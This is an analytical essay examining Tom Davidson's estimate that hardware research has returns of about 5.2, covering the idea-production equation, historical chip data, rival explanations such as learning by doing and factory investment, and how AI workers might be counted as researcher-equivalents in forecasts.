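Davidson got his 5.2 by dividing one growth rate by another. GPU price-performance grew at 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%, and 28 divided by 5.4 is 5.2. The division means something only if an equation connects the two rates. The usual equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it, write it like this:

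growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, here FLOP/$, and I is the research done in a year. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall. The difficulty exponent β sets how fast research gets harder as chips improve. The parallel-work exponent λ sets how much a year's progress rises with that year's research. Davidson's main calculation assumes λ is 1, so doubling the research in a year doubles that year's growth. If λ were below 1, doubling the research would less than double the growth.

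Two older models of progress are special cases of this equation. If β is 0 and λ is 1, a fixed number of researchers keeps a technology growing at a fixed rate, an assumption that Bloom and colleagues tested and rejected. If both exponents are 0, growth equals θ regardless of research spending, and the equation becomes a time trend.

### From yearly research to a running total

Davidson's rule concerns cumulative research, while the equation contains only this year's research. With λ at 1, a few steps of algebra lead from one to the other:

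1. Multiply both sides by A^β. Now A^β × (growth rate of A) = θ × I.
2. A^β grows β times as fast as A does, so the amount added to A^β each year is β × A^β × (growth rate of A). By step 1, that amount is βθ × I.
3. Add up the years. If A was close to zero when research began, A^β = βθ × R, where R is all the research so far.
4. Raise both sides to the power 1/β. Now A = (βθ × R)^(1/β).

FLOP/$ is therefore proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. When R doubles, A is multiplied by 2^(1/β), so it doubles 1/β times. The exponent 1/β is r, the returns to hardware research. An r of 5.2 corresponds to a β of 0.19.

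The assumption in step 3 would fail if the first chips depended heavily on work not counted in the running total, but this would have little effect on an estimate from recent decades. By Davidson's figures, FLOP/$ rose about ten-billionfold between 1970 and 2008, which multiplies A^β by more than 80. Anything the industry inherited in 1970 could therefore account for only about 1% of A^β by 2008.

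There is another route to r, which also works when λ isn't 1. Suppose that research and FLOP/$ both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the growth of I^λ must exactly offset the growth of A^β. This means that λ × (growth of I) = β × (growth of A), or

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of I

Under the equation, growth in FLOP/$ tends towards this steady path. With β at 0.19 and research growing at 5.4% a year, FLOP/$ growth of 40% a year would make research 7.7% harder each year. Difficulty would be rising faster than research, so FLOP/$ growth would slow. If FLOP/$ growth were below 28%, research would be rising faster than difficulty, and FLOP/$ growth would pick up. The choice between yearly and cumulative research in the division matters only off the steady path, because on it both grow at the same rate.

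Davidson writes the difficulty exponent as 1 − φ, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, writes it as φ.

### What an r of 5.2 means

At an r of 5.2, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/5.2), or 1.14, for FLOP/$ to double. Each doubling therefore takes about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose the industry spends $80 billion a year, which adds 5% to a cumulative total of $1.6 trillion. The next doubling of FLOP/$ would cost about $228 billion and the one after it $261 billion. If annual spending stayed constant, the two would take 2.9 and 3.3 years.

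The extra 14% adds up slowly. After ten doublings, when a dollar buys a thousand times as much computation, the next doubling takes 3.8 times as much research as the first. This increase is unusually slow compared with other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip, 3.4 for the productivity of the American economy as a whole, and at least 4.5 for corn yields. Each doubling takes more than ten times as much research as the last when β is 3.4, and more than twenty times as much when it is 4.5.

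This seems to clash with their finding that research productivity fell faster in chips, at 6.8% a year, than in the economy as a whole, at 5.3%. Both can be true because productivity falls at β times the technology's growth rate. Transistor counts grew 35% a year, so even a β of 0.2 lowered productivity by 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that it was worthwhile for companies to keep adding researchers even as each one achieved less.

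Research on AI software also seems to reach diminishing returns sooner than research on chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, each doubling takes 44% to 78% more research than the last.

These comparisons need care because r depends on how the technology is measured as well as on the research, so the value of 5.2 applies only to computation per dollar. For example, if engineers halve the width of a transistor, four times as many fit in the same area but only twice as many fit along a line. Someone who counted transistors along a line instead of on a chip would therefore find half as many doublings from the same research, and so half the r. Both measures are valid. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that should grow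 exponentially when research does, which rules out some candidates but leaves both of these.

### Davidson's four estimates

Davidson did the division for four periods. The last column translates his r into the extra research that each doubling takes.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP/$ | r | Extra research per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 | 11% |
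| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 | 10% |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 | 17% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 | 14% |

The table's four rows overlap, so they contain less information than four separate estimates would. For the three periods that end by 2018, Davidson read FLOP/$ off a chart in Bio Anchors at only three dates (1970, 2008 and 2018). The figures for 1970–2018 are the average of those for the two shorter periods, weighted by length. The GPU estimate uses Epoch AI's data for FLOP/$, but it covers mostly the same years as the 2008–2018 estimate and has the same research growth. The table therefore gives one estimate for the decades before 2008 and two competing estimates for the years since, which differ because GPUs improved faster than the chips in the Bio Anchors data.

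Each r is one average growth rate divided by another. Davidson did not run a regression, which would have used the ups and downs within each period and given a margin of error. Erdil and colleagues call dividing growth rates the "naive" method and consider it suitable for back-of-the-envelope calculations and order-of-magnitude estimates. They say Davidson used it and Bloom and colleagues did roughly the same.

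They also explain that a full fit needs the level of the technology on at least four dates, because the equation has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, and each pair of dates supplies one condition on them. Separating the trend from the noise in real data takes even more dates. Davidson avoided the problem by fixing λ at 1 and dividing. But two dates always produce some value of r, even if the equation is false, so no single row of his table can test the equation.

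Comparing the rows provides a rough test, since the equation with a fixed β implies the same r in every period. With the GPU value of 5.2 and research growing at 8.5% a year, the equation predicts that FLOP/$ would have grown 44% a year from 1970 to 2008. It actually grew 61% a year, and over 38 years the gap compounds to a factor of about 600. An r of 7.1, fitted to 1970–2008, would have predicted 38% annual growth for the following decade, but the actual figure was 23%.

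So a single r does not fit the whole period. Perhaps research has been getting harder faster than the equation allows, or perhaps the spending series or the chip data omit something that changed around 2008. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the ratios alone. Davidson used 5.2 as his median estimate of the present r, and thought that r could be higher if returns went back towards their long-run level, or lower if they had worsened since 2018. His simulation also lowers r as chips approach physical limits.

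*GATE* cites his estimate with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, which are the lowest and highest values in the table, not a confidence interval. If the research figure were exactly right, Epoch AI's 95% interval for the GPU doubling time, 2.24 to 2.72 years, would put r between 4.7 and 5.7. Most of the uncertainty in r comes from the research figure.

### How r depends on the research counted

The rows below differ only in which of Bloom and colleagues' alternative research series they use, so they show how much that choice matters. In every row, transistor counts grow at 35% a year between 1971 and 2014.

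| Research series | Growth of yearly research | r for transistor counts | Extra research per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4.8% | 7.3 | 10% |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 5.6% | 6.3 | 12% |
| Baseline | 6.8% | 5.1 | 15% |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 7.6% | 4.6 | 16% |
| Intel only, narrow | 13.6% | 2.6 | 31% |

The baseline value of 5.1 is close to Davidson's 5.2, but the match only weakly supports either estimate, because Davidson measured both chips and research differently and the differences happen to cancel out.

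Davidson's choices of the running total and the price index can be checked separately. The yearly research budget grew by only about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. The running total grew faster because its growth rate had not yet fallen to match the slower growth in yearly spending. With λ at 1, Davidson is right to use the running total, since A^β follows R and not I (step 3 above). A forecaster who mistakenly used the yearly figure would divide 28% by 4%, get an r of 7, and overstate r by a third.

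The other choice is which price index to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which applies the same kind of division to AI software, calculates research growth as spending growth minus growth in the prices laboratories pay for researchers, computing and other inputs. Consumer prices only approximate these input prices. If the cost of chip research rose one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices, real research grew at 4.4% instead of 5.4%, and r is 6.4.

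Counting only the companies closest to AI chips changes r much more, and in the opposite direction. Nvidia's research spending grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. If cumulative research had grown at that rate, the same 28% growth in GPU price-performance would give an r of about 1.5, and each doubling would take 60% more research than the last. The difference between 1.5 and 5.2 comes entirely from the choice of whose research to count. This is an extreme case, since Nvidia's GPUs also depend on research at TSMC, where spending grew only 4% to 5% a year, and at TSMC's suppliers. The five years also cover less than a third of the period over which Epoch AI measured the GPUs.

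A low r doesn't by itself make for a pessimistic forecast. Since r is past growth in FLOP/$ divided by past growth in research, multiplying it by future growth in research amounts to this:

future growth of FLOP/$ = past growth of FLOP/$ × (future growth of research ÷ past growth of research)

Only the ratio in brackets matters. A forecaster who believes that research on AI chips has been growing at 19% a year and expects 60% gets the same forecast as one who believes that industry research has been growing at 5.4% and expects 17%. Using one measure for past research and another for future research leads to errors. If the research behind GPUs was already growing at 19%, a future rate of 17% would be a slight slowdown, and FLOP/$ would grow at 25% a year.

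### A forecast from human research alone

Davidson applied his r to the years after the "wake up", when he expected spending on chip research to surge. He left out research done by AI systems, which his simulation handles separately. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has separate production functions, formulas that turn inputs into outputs, for hardware research, software research, and goods and services.

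He based his guess of 17% growth in annual research spending on loosely relevant trends:

- American defence research grew at 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and federal civilian research at 17% between 1950 and 1966.
- Space research grew at 36% a year between 1954 and 1966, though from a small base.
- The fields that Bloom and his co-authors studied grew at between 2% and 10% a year.
- Research spending at ASML and Nvidia had recently grown at 17% and 19% a year.

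He thought enough capable people worked in finance, physics and other parts of materials science for the field to double every three or four years. He would have been surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%. He also reasoned that demand would be strong, because a developer about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a single training run could afford to spend $500 billion on research that doubled FLOP/$.

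Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives 88% growth in FLOP/$ a year, a doubling every nine months. This forecast is the most exposed to the problem of mixed measures. ASML and Nvidia helped produce the GPU gains that Davidson used to calculate r, and their research was already growing at about 17%. The forecast holds if the rest of the industry lagged behind them and could catch up. But if their research mattered most for GPUs, much of the acceleration has already happened, and it brought 28% growth instead of 88%.

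Because the cumulative total responds slowly, Davidson expected chips to take more than ten years to reach the nine-month doubling. The next table keeps r at 5.2 and assumes that the total is growing at 5% when annual spending starts to grow at 17%.

| Years after the "wake up" | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP/$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% | 32 months |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% | 19 months |
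| 10 | 11.8% | 61% | 14 months |
| 15 | 14.3% | 74% | 11 months |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% | 10 months |

Over the first ten years, FLOP/$ rises 79-fold. It would have risen 13-fold without the surge, and about 7,000-fold if the total had grown at 17% from the first day. Quoting the 88% growth rate without the lag therefore overstates the first decade's progress by a factor of nearly 100.

Because the formula raises cumulative research to a high power, modest changes in the assumptions greatly change the projected gain. With an r of 4.3 the ten-year gain is 37-fold, and with 7.1 it is about 390-fold. If annual spending doubled immediately and then grew at 17%, the gain at an r of 5.2 would be about 800-fold instead of 79-fold.

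*GATE* uses the same 5.2, but its chip speeds respond much more slowly to research. It keeps the equation in its original form, with yearly research spending in dollars and a λ of 0.14. Epoch AI got 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, an estimate for research labour taken from work on a chess program, by 0.35, because extra money buys proportionally less extra labour. To find β, however, it divided the original 0.4 by 5.2, which gives 0.077. This is wrong because Davidson's 5.2 describes the returns to research spending in dollars, not to research labour.

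The returns to a dollar of research in *GATE* are therefore 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or about 1.8. Matching Davidson's 5.2 would require a β of 0.027. On a steady path with research spending growing at 17% a year, FLOP/$ would grow at 31% a year with *GATE*'s returns, compared with 88% with Davidson's. FLOP/$ growth in *GATE* starts at 27.5% a year, and a surge in spending of the size Davidson imagined would raise it only to about 28% after ten years, even before allowing for physical limits. Users can change both exponents, but with the default values, research spending hardly affects the forecast of chip progress.

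## Does research spending explain the gains?

Davidson's division would give an r of 5.2 even if chip research had achieved nothing, because any running total that grew 5.4% a year between 2006 and 2022 would give the same result. Forecasting the effect of a surge in research requires an r that measures how much faster chips would have improved if the industry had done more research.

### What steady growth hides

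Suppose research caused only part of the 28% annual growth in GPU price-performance, and the rest would have happened anyway. Then

growth of FLOP/$ = background growth + causal r × growth of cumulative research

The table splits the 28% in four ways. Its last two columns give the forecast if cumulative research grew at 17%, the long-run rate Davidson expected after the "wake up".

| Share of past growth caused by research | Causal r | Growth of FLOP/$, research at 5.4% | Growth of FLOP/$, research at 17% | Doubling time, research at 17% |
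|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.2 | 28% | 88% | 9 months |
| Half | 2.6 | 28% | 58% | 14 months |
| A quarter | 1.3 | 28% | 43% | 19 months |
| None | 0 | 28% | 28% | 30 months |

All four rows fit the GPU history equally well because research growth hardly changed over those years. Their predictions differ only if that growth changes in the future.

More years of data would help if research growth had swung up and down, but a running total smooths out most of the swings. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) derived a formula for this smoothing in cumulative production, and it holds for any total built up year by year. When yearly research spending grows at about 5% on average, the total's growth rate varies only about a sixth as much as that of yearly spending. If yearly growth typically strays 10 percentage points from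 its average, growth of the total strays by 1.6 points. At an r of 5.2, that would move FLOP/$ growth by 8 points, which is easy to miss in a series where one new chip generation moves it by far more.

Two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so a regression alone doesn't show that research spending explains the gains. Lafond and colleagues regressed the cost of 51 technologies on cumulative production, and about half of the regressions showed a standard warning sign of a spurious fit. They therefore compared yearly changes in cost with yearly changes in cumulative production. They concede that this helps little when cumulative production grows smoothly, as it usually does.

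Their formula for forecast errors also matters for Davidson. Even if the rule is true, its slope is only an estimate, and the error from that estimate grows when the future differs from the past. In a ten-year forecast based on sixteen years of data, the typical error (on a logarithmic scale) would be about twice as large if cumulative research grew at 17% instead of 5.4%.

### Learning from production

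In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant proportion, roughly 20%, each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law. They usually attribute it to learning by doing, meaning that workers and managers find better ways to make a product as they make it. If you replace cumulative research with cumulative production in Davidson's rule, you get Wright's law.

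Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law against other rules on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, but a plain time trend was nearly as accurate. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A rule that combined production and time fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

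The two leading rules were nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, even though they applied it using actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

Their data include transistors and DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. Over 38 years, the price of a transistor fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year while cumulative production grew at 58%, so each doubling of production came with about 0.85 halvings of the price. Yearly changes in transistor prices deviated from Wright's law by 22.6 percentage points and from a time trend by 24.0. For DRAM, the figures were 38.0 and 38.3. Davidson could have based a chip forecast on production instead of research and fit the historical data about as well.

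Wright's law also has a problem with cause and effect. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so falling costs raise production as well as resulting from it. Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that trying to separate learning from outside technical change will generally make estimates of learning too high. Research budgets have the same problem, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. Better chips therefore lead to more research, whatever made them better. Davidson put the industry's yearly sales at about $550 billion and its research at about $70 billion. If research always took the same share of sales, cumulative research and cumulative sales would grow at the same rate, and we couldn't tell from the two totals which one mattered, however much data we had.

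Economists need a case where production changed for reasons other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War, when battlefield needs set demand. Production rose steeply and then fell, so it didn't simply increase with time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet hours of work per car kept falling. The study covers 152 monthly series on labour productivity and the unit costs of more than 500 products. On average, about half of the fall in costs was associated with production experience and half with the passage of time, though products differed a lot.

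This is good evidence that production experience lowers costs, but it doesn't show how. Companies that build more also tend to do more research, and the wartime data don't separate the two. We can't infer the right split for GPUs from armoured cars, but they do show that an even split, as in the second row of the table above, is a realistic possibility.

There are reasons to doubt that learning by doing explains most of the progress in chips. A factory wastes fewer chips after making millions of copies of one design, but much of that experience may be useless for the next design. According to the same review, Irwin and Klenow found in 1994 that experience with one generation of DRAM lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved a great deal before anyone sold them, when there was little production to learn from.

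Production and research may well both contribute to the gains. Energy economists sometimes estimate the two effects together with a two-factor learning curve. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that a curve that includes only production overstates its effect by counting gains that came from research. Davidson's rule includes only research, so it overstates the effect of research if production also contributed.

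### Factories, outside research and one-off gains

Chip companies also need new factories to turn research into cheaper chips. Davidson noted that TSMC's capital spending was growing much faster than its research budget. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks the cost of making a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

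From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new generation of manufacturing equipment arrived about every three years and halved the area per transistor. Each generation made silicon more expensive to process, but factories occasionally switched to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which companies cut chips. A larger wafer yields more chips for little more work. Over the long run, these switches kept processing costs per area nearly constant, so a transistor became about 21% cheaper each year.

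The industry last switched to larger wafers around 2002, when it adopted a diameter of 300 millimetres. It expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with a new manufacturing generation about ten years later, but Intel adopted that generation without them, and by 2018 their introduction looked highly uncertain. Wafers had stopped getting larger, which removed one source of cheaper transistors, while research budgets kept growing.

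Gains from investment in equipment can also be mistaken for gains from other sources. During the Second World War, American shipyards needed less and less labour to build each Liberty cargo ship, and economists long treated this as a standard example of learning by doing. Thompson later collected better figures on the yards' equipment and found that it explained most of the improvement. A study of chips that left out factories could similarly attribute the factories' contribution to research.

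Progress in manufacturing also depended on how well companies worked together. In the mid-1990s, new generations of manufacturing technology began to arrive every two years instead of every three, which raised the expected fall in transistor costs from 21% to almost 30% a year. Flamm traces this to a shared plan, first drawn up by the American research consortium SEMATECH, that helped makers of equipment, materials and chips have their parts of each generation ready at the same time. Growth in research spending was gradually slowing over these decades, so a surge in spending does not easily explain the faster pace. Better coordination presumably made research more productive. Research can still be a cause of progress, but this episode is evidence against a fixed relation between research spending and the rate of progress.

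Chips also benefit from research in other fields. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites Magee and colleagues, who compared patents with performance and found that technologies kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents measure research effort, Davidson's equation implies that progress in such a field should slow down. Ideas from other fields might explain why it didn't. But patents are a rough measure of effort, so the finding is only modest evidence for this explanation.

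Some of the gains came from steps that engineers can take only once or a few times, such as adding tensor cores and using shorter number formats. Those two steps were products of research, so they aren't an alternative explanation to it, but they make r a less reliable guide to the future because they may have given unusually large gains for the money. Larger chips and higher power add less to FLOP/$ than to speed, since a bigger chip usually costs more. FLOP/$ still somewhat overstates the gains from higher power, because the purchase price leaves out electricity. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, power consumption rose 4.5% a year. If speed rose in proportion to power, that accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the 34% yearly growth in 16-bit speed per dollar.

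Their study also describes how Nvidia now joins two large pieces of silicon into one GPU, because single pieces were approaching the largest size the patterning machines can print. Splitting a chip into smaller pieces can also lower costs, since a defect then ruins less silicon. Nvidia had already sold cards with several pieces in the 2010s, but the link between them was slow.

These explanations matter most when research rises and production doesn't. The next table shows what would happen if the industry suddenly doubled its yearly research spending while production and factory building continued to follow their past trends. In each row, one source accounts for all past gains.

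| Source of past gains | Effect on the 28% growth of FLOP/$ |
|---|---|
| Chip research | Doubles to 56% at once |
| Learning from production | None |
| Investment in factories | None until companies also build more factories |
| Research in other fields | None unless that research also rises |
| One-off steps | A burst of growth if engineers find new steps sooner, then a slowdown if few are left |

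A large AI research workforce would make research grow faster than production and factory investment, at least at first, because companies could add AI researchers faster than they could build factories. Historically, all three mostly rose together.

### The slowdown after 2008

Davidson's best historical evidence is that research growth and chip progress slowed together. The r that fits 1970–2008 implies that slower research growth would have cut FLOP/$ growth from 61% to 38% a year. It actually fell to 23%, so slower research growth accounts for 23 of the 38 percentage points lost, or about three-fifths. With the GPU figure of 28% for the later period, it accounts for 23 of 33 points.

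Extending the earlier time trend from 2008 to 2018 would have overestimated FLOP/$ about 45-fold. Davidson's research rule would have overestimated it about 4.5-fold if the industry's spending had been known in advance. This is a good reason to prefer the rule to a fixed doubling time over long periods.

It is still only one comparison between two periods. Any other series whose growth slowed by the right amount would have performed as well, and a forecaster could have dropped the old time trend once it began to fail. The year 2008 has no special importance, since it is one of the three dates for which Davidson had a figure.

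Flamm's account suggests that the slowdown had several causes, which took effect at different times. Computer processor speeds were already growing much more slowly in the early 2000s than in the late 1990s. Intel's figures show that the area per transistor shrank by only 38% per generation between about 2002 and 2012, compared with a historical norm of 50%, mainly because the wiring in its processors became more complex. With a new generation every two years, this lowers the yearly gain in density from 35% to 24%. Generations kept arriving at that pace until 2014, so longer gaps between them can't explain the first half of the slow decade. After 2014, Intel's gap grew to nearly four years.

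Davidson could reasonably reply that all of this happened because research became harder. But his equation already includes a steady rise in difficulty, and the slowdown was larger than it allows. Part of the earlier progress may have come from sources, such as larger wafers, that had little to do with the amount of research.

### The forecast for the 2020s

Later data provide one test of the rule, since Davidson did not use them to fit it. In 2023 he expected cumulative research to grow at about 5% a year and then slow further towards 4%, unless spending surged first. At an r of 5.2, that implies FLOP/$ growth of 26% a year, falling towards 21%. Epoch AI's trend for 2023–2025 is 40% a year in continuous terms.

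Spending grew faster than he expected, which could explain part of the gap. The next table therefore applies the research rule to the actual research figures. For each period, both rules are fitted only to earlier data.

| Period | Time trend | Research rule | Actual growth of FLOP/$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2018, rules fitted to 1970–2008 | 61% | 38% | 23% |
| 2023–2025, rules fitted to GPUs in 2006–2022 | 28% | 28–31% | 40%, on a different measure |

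Cumulative research would have to grow about 7.7% a year to produce 40% growth at an r of 5.2. That would require yearly spending roughly 50% higher than Davidson expected. By 2024, spending was probably 6% to 20% higher than he expected, which implies that cumulative research grew 5.3% to 5.9% a year.

The mismatch is less serious because the 40% is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 31% to 51% in continuous terms, which corresponds to growth in cumulative research of between 5.9% and 9.7%. The highest estimate of research growth just reaches the bottom of that range. An r of 7.1, the value for 1970–2008, would predict between 38% and 42%, which matches the 40% very well. But if the rule can explain faster progress with an r of 7.1 and slower progress with an r of 4.3, this match is only weak evidence for it.

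The result also depends on whose research is counted. Counting only Nvidia's gave an r of about 1.5. On that basis, the company's 47% budget increase in 2024 would have raised growth in its cumulative research total from 19% to nearly 23% within a year, and forecast growth in FLOP/$ to about 33%. This is closer to the measured trend, but it relies on the company whose budget grew fastest.

The change of measure is a bigger problem. Davidson fitted his rule to ordinary 32-bit speed per dollar, while Epoch's newer series uses bit-adjusted speed. On Epoch's measure, growth from the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025 was also 40% a year, which suggests that progress may not have sped up after 2022, although two chips are weak evidence. On Davidson's measure, growth between the same two chips was only 3.5% a year, a far sharper slowdown than he predicted.

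Three years are also too few to detect the slowdown he had in mind. His rule implied that the rate would fall about two points, from 28% in the period he fitted to 26% in the mid-2020s, while Epoch's interval is 20 points wide. The average chip bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than the average chip bought in 2023, and the average rose another 91% in 2025. Leaving out 2025 would lower the trend from 40% to about 17% a year.

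The same data provide a rough check on whether learning from production explains the gains. According to Epoch's figures, customers spent about five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023, after inflation, and got about twelve times as much computing power. If learning from the production of AI chips were the main source of progress and worked quickly, price-performance should have grown much faster than before. On the bit-adjusted measure, it apparently did not. However, Nvidia had designed many of those chips before the boom, and AI chips share factories and equipment with phones and laptops, whose production grew much less. Forecasters who use Wright's law must therefore decide whose production to count, as Davidson had to do with research.

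A fairer test would use one measure of FLOP/$ throughout and cover several generations of chips. If research spending keeps growing at 7% to 11% a year after inflation, cumulative spending will be growing at 5.8% to 7.6% a year by 2030. Davidson's rule would then predict FLOP/$ growth of 30% to 40% a year, compared with 28% for the time trend. A few more years of chip data could distinguish the two forecasts only if the rule's prediction were at the upper end of that range.

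## Counting AI work as human research work

People did nearly all of the research behind past gains in FLOP/$, so a forecaster who expects AI systems to do much of the future research has to convert the AI work into the equation's unit. The usual unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that produces as much research as one human researcher.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures the combined output of people and AI systems by the number of remote human workers who would add the same value without AI. He specifies remote workers because an AI system without a robot body can't do physical work. If people and AI systems together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 remote workers would have made without AI, their output is 1,000 worker equivalents. He counts the two together because there is no right way to divide the credit while each still depends on the other.

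### From computation to researchers

If AI systems can do everything a remote researcher does, the conversion takes three steps:

1. Divide the available computation by the computation one AI worker needs. The result is the number of AI workers.
2. Multiply by how much one AI worker gets done compared with one human, given its speed, hours and quality. The result is the number of researcher-equivalents.
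3. Add these to the human researchers and put the total into the equation as the year's research.

Davidson works through an example for research on AI software and says the estimate for chips works the same way. A developer trains an AI system with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run copies of it. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s to do as much per second as a person, the developer can run about 100 million copies.

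As a smaller example, suppose developers set aside 10^20 FLOP/s for chip research, which is a million A100s by Davidson's figure. That is enough to run 10,000 AI workers at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Suppose each one matches a human researcher in speed and quality but works 168 hours a week instead of 40. Each then counts as 4.2 researchers, and all 10,000 count as 42,000. If 300,000 people already do chip research, the total rises by 14%. Under Davidson's rule, growth in cumulative research would rise at once from 5% to 5.7% a year, and growth in FLOP/$ from 26% to 30%.

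The next table changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are based on Davidson's figures, except for the lowest output per worker, which comes from counting an AI worker as one person.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Range | Extra research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per AI worker | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^17 to 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.4% to 140% |
| Output of one AI worker, in human researchers | 4.2 | 1 to 60 | 3.3% to 200% |
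| Human chip researchers | 300,000 | 1.6 million to 160,000 | 2.6% to 26% |

The assumed computation per AI worker changes the result most, by a factor of 100. Davidson cites 10^15 FLOP/s as a standard median estimate for the human brain, uses 10^16 in the software example, and uses 10^17 as the central value in his simulation for an AI system that can do every cognitive task. AI workers add less than 0.1% to chip research if all three assumptions are at their pessimistic ends, and multiply it more than 38-fold if all three are at their optimistic ends. The number of available chips matters just as much, but it is easier to estimate because forecasters can count chips.

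The computation each AI worker needs also determines whether anyone would use one. At $1 an hour for an A100, a worker that needs 10^15 FLOP/s costs $10 an hour, while one that needs 10^17 costs $1,000, more than most engineers cost. These figures assume 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year, roughly the recent pace for training, the $1,000 would fall to $10 in a little over four years. But Davidson notes that an algorithm can make training cheaper without making the finished system cheaper to run.

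The factor of 60 is Davidson's "guesstimate" of how much more an AI researcher would get done than a human one. AI researchers could think faster, wouldn't sleep or take time off, might be better motivated and coordinated, and could all be copies of the best one. Some of these advantages are easy to count twice. A copy that thinks ten times as fast also uses about ten times the computation, so the same chips run a tenth as many copies and the total work stays the same. Davidson also defines the 10^16 FLOP/s as the computation needed to match a human's work after adjusting for quality, so step 1 may already include part of the advantage in quality. Longer hours do increase the total work, but only by a factor of about four.

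The number of human researchers is also uncertain. Davidson's simulation assumes that 16 million people worked on hardware research in 2022, which he thinks is 10 to 100 times too high. He says this matters little in the simulation, where the size of the largest training run nearly always determines when AI takes over a task. It matters more in the example above, because 42,000 researcher-equivalents add proportionally much less to a workforce of 16 million than to one of 300,000.

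### When AI can do only some of the work

Adding AI workers to human ones assumes that AI can take over any part of a researcher's job. Davidson expects it to take over tasks gradually. He says AI can "readily perform" a task if companies could profitably use it for that task within a year of making this a priority. It can "readily automate" the task if there are also enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Even then, people might keep doing the task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses "automatability" to mean AI's ability to make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, whether or not companies use AI this way.

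To model the period in between, Davidson treats research as a large number of tasks. AI takes over some of them, and the people who did them move to the rest. The formula he uses is known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

research = [(1 − f) × (H ÷ (1 − f))^ρ + f × (M ÷ f)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over, H is the number of human researchers, and M is the AI workforce in researcher-equivalents, measured only on the tasks it can do. The exponent ρ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If ρ is 1, tasks are interchangeable and the formula reduces to H + M, the addition in step 3. If ρ is negative, the tasks with the least work done on them limit the total.

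Suppose there are 300,000 human researchers and an AI workforce equivalent to 3 million more. AI has taken over half the tasks, and ρ is −0.5, a value Davidson suggests testing. The people now have half as many tasks, so each of their tasks gets twice as much work as before, while each automated task gets 20 times as much. The formula gives [0.5 × 2^(−0.5) + 0.5 × 20^(−0.5)]^(−2), or about 4.6 times the original research input. Research therefore proceeds as if there were 1.4 million researchers, while simple addition would give 3.3 million.

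The table shows research as a multiple of what the people would do alone, with half the tasks automated.

| AI workforce ÷ human workforce | Addition (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 101 | 20 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 64 | 8 |

In the top row, AI does the work that people used to do on its half of the tasks, so the whole gain comes from people moving to the other half. The choice of ρ therefore hardly matters when the AI workforce is small, but it matters more than the number of AI workers when that workforce is very large. At a ρ of −0.5, increasing the AI workforce from ten to a hundred times the human workforce raises research by less than half.

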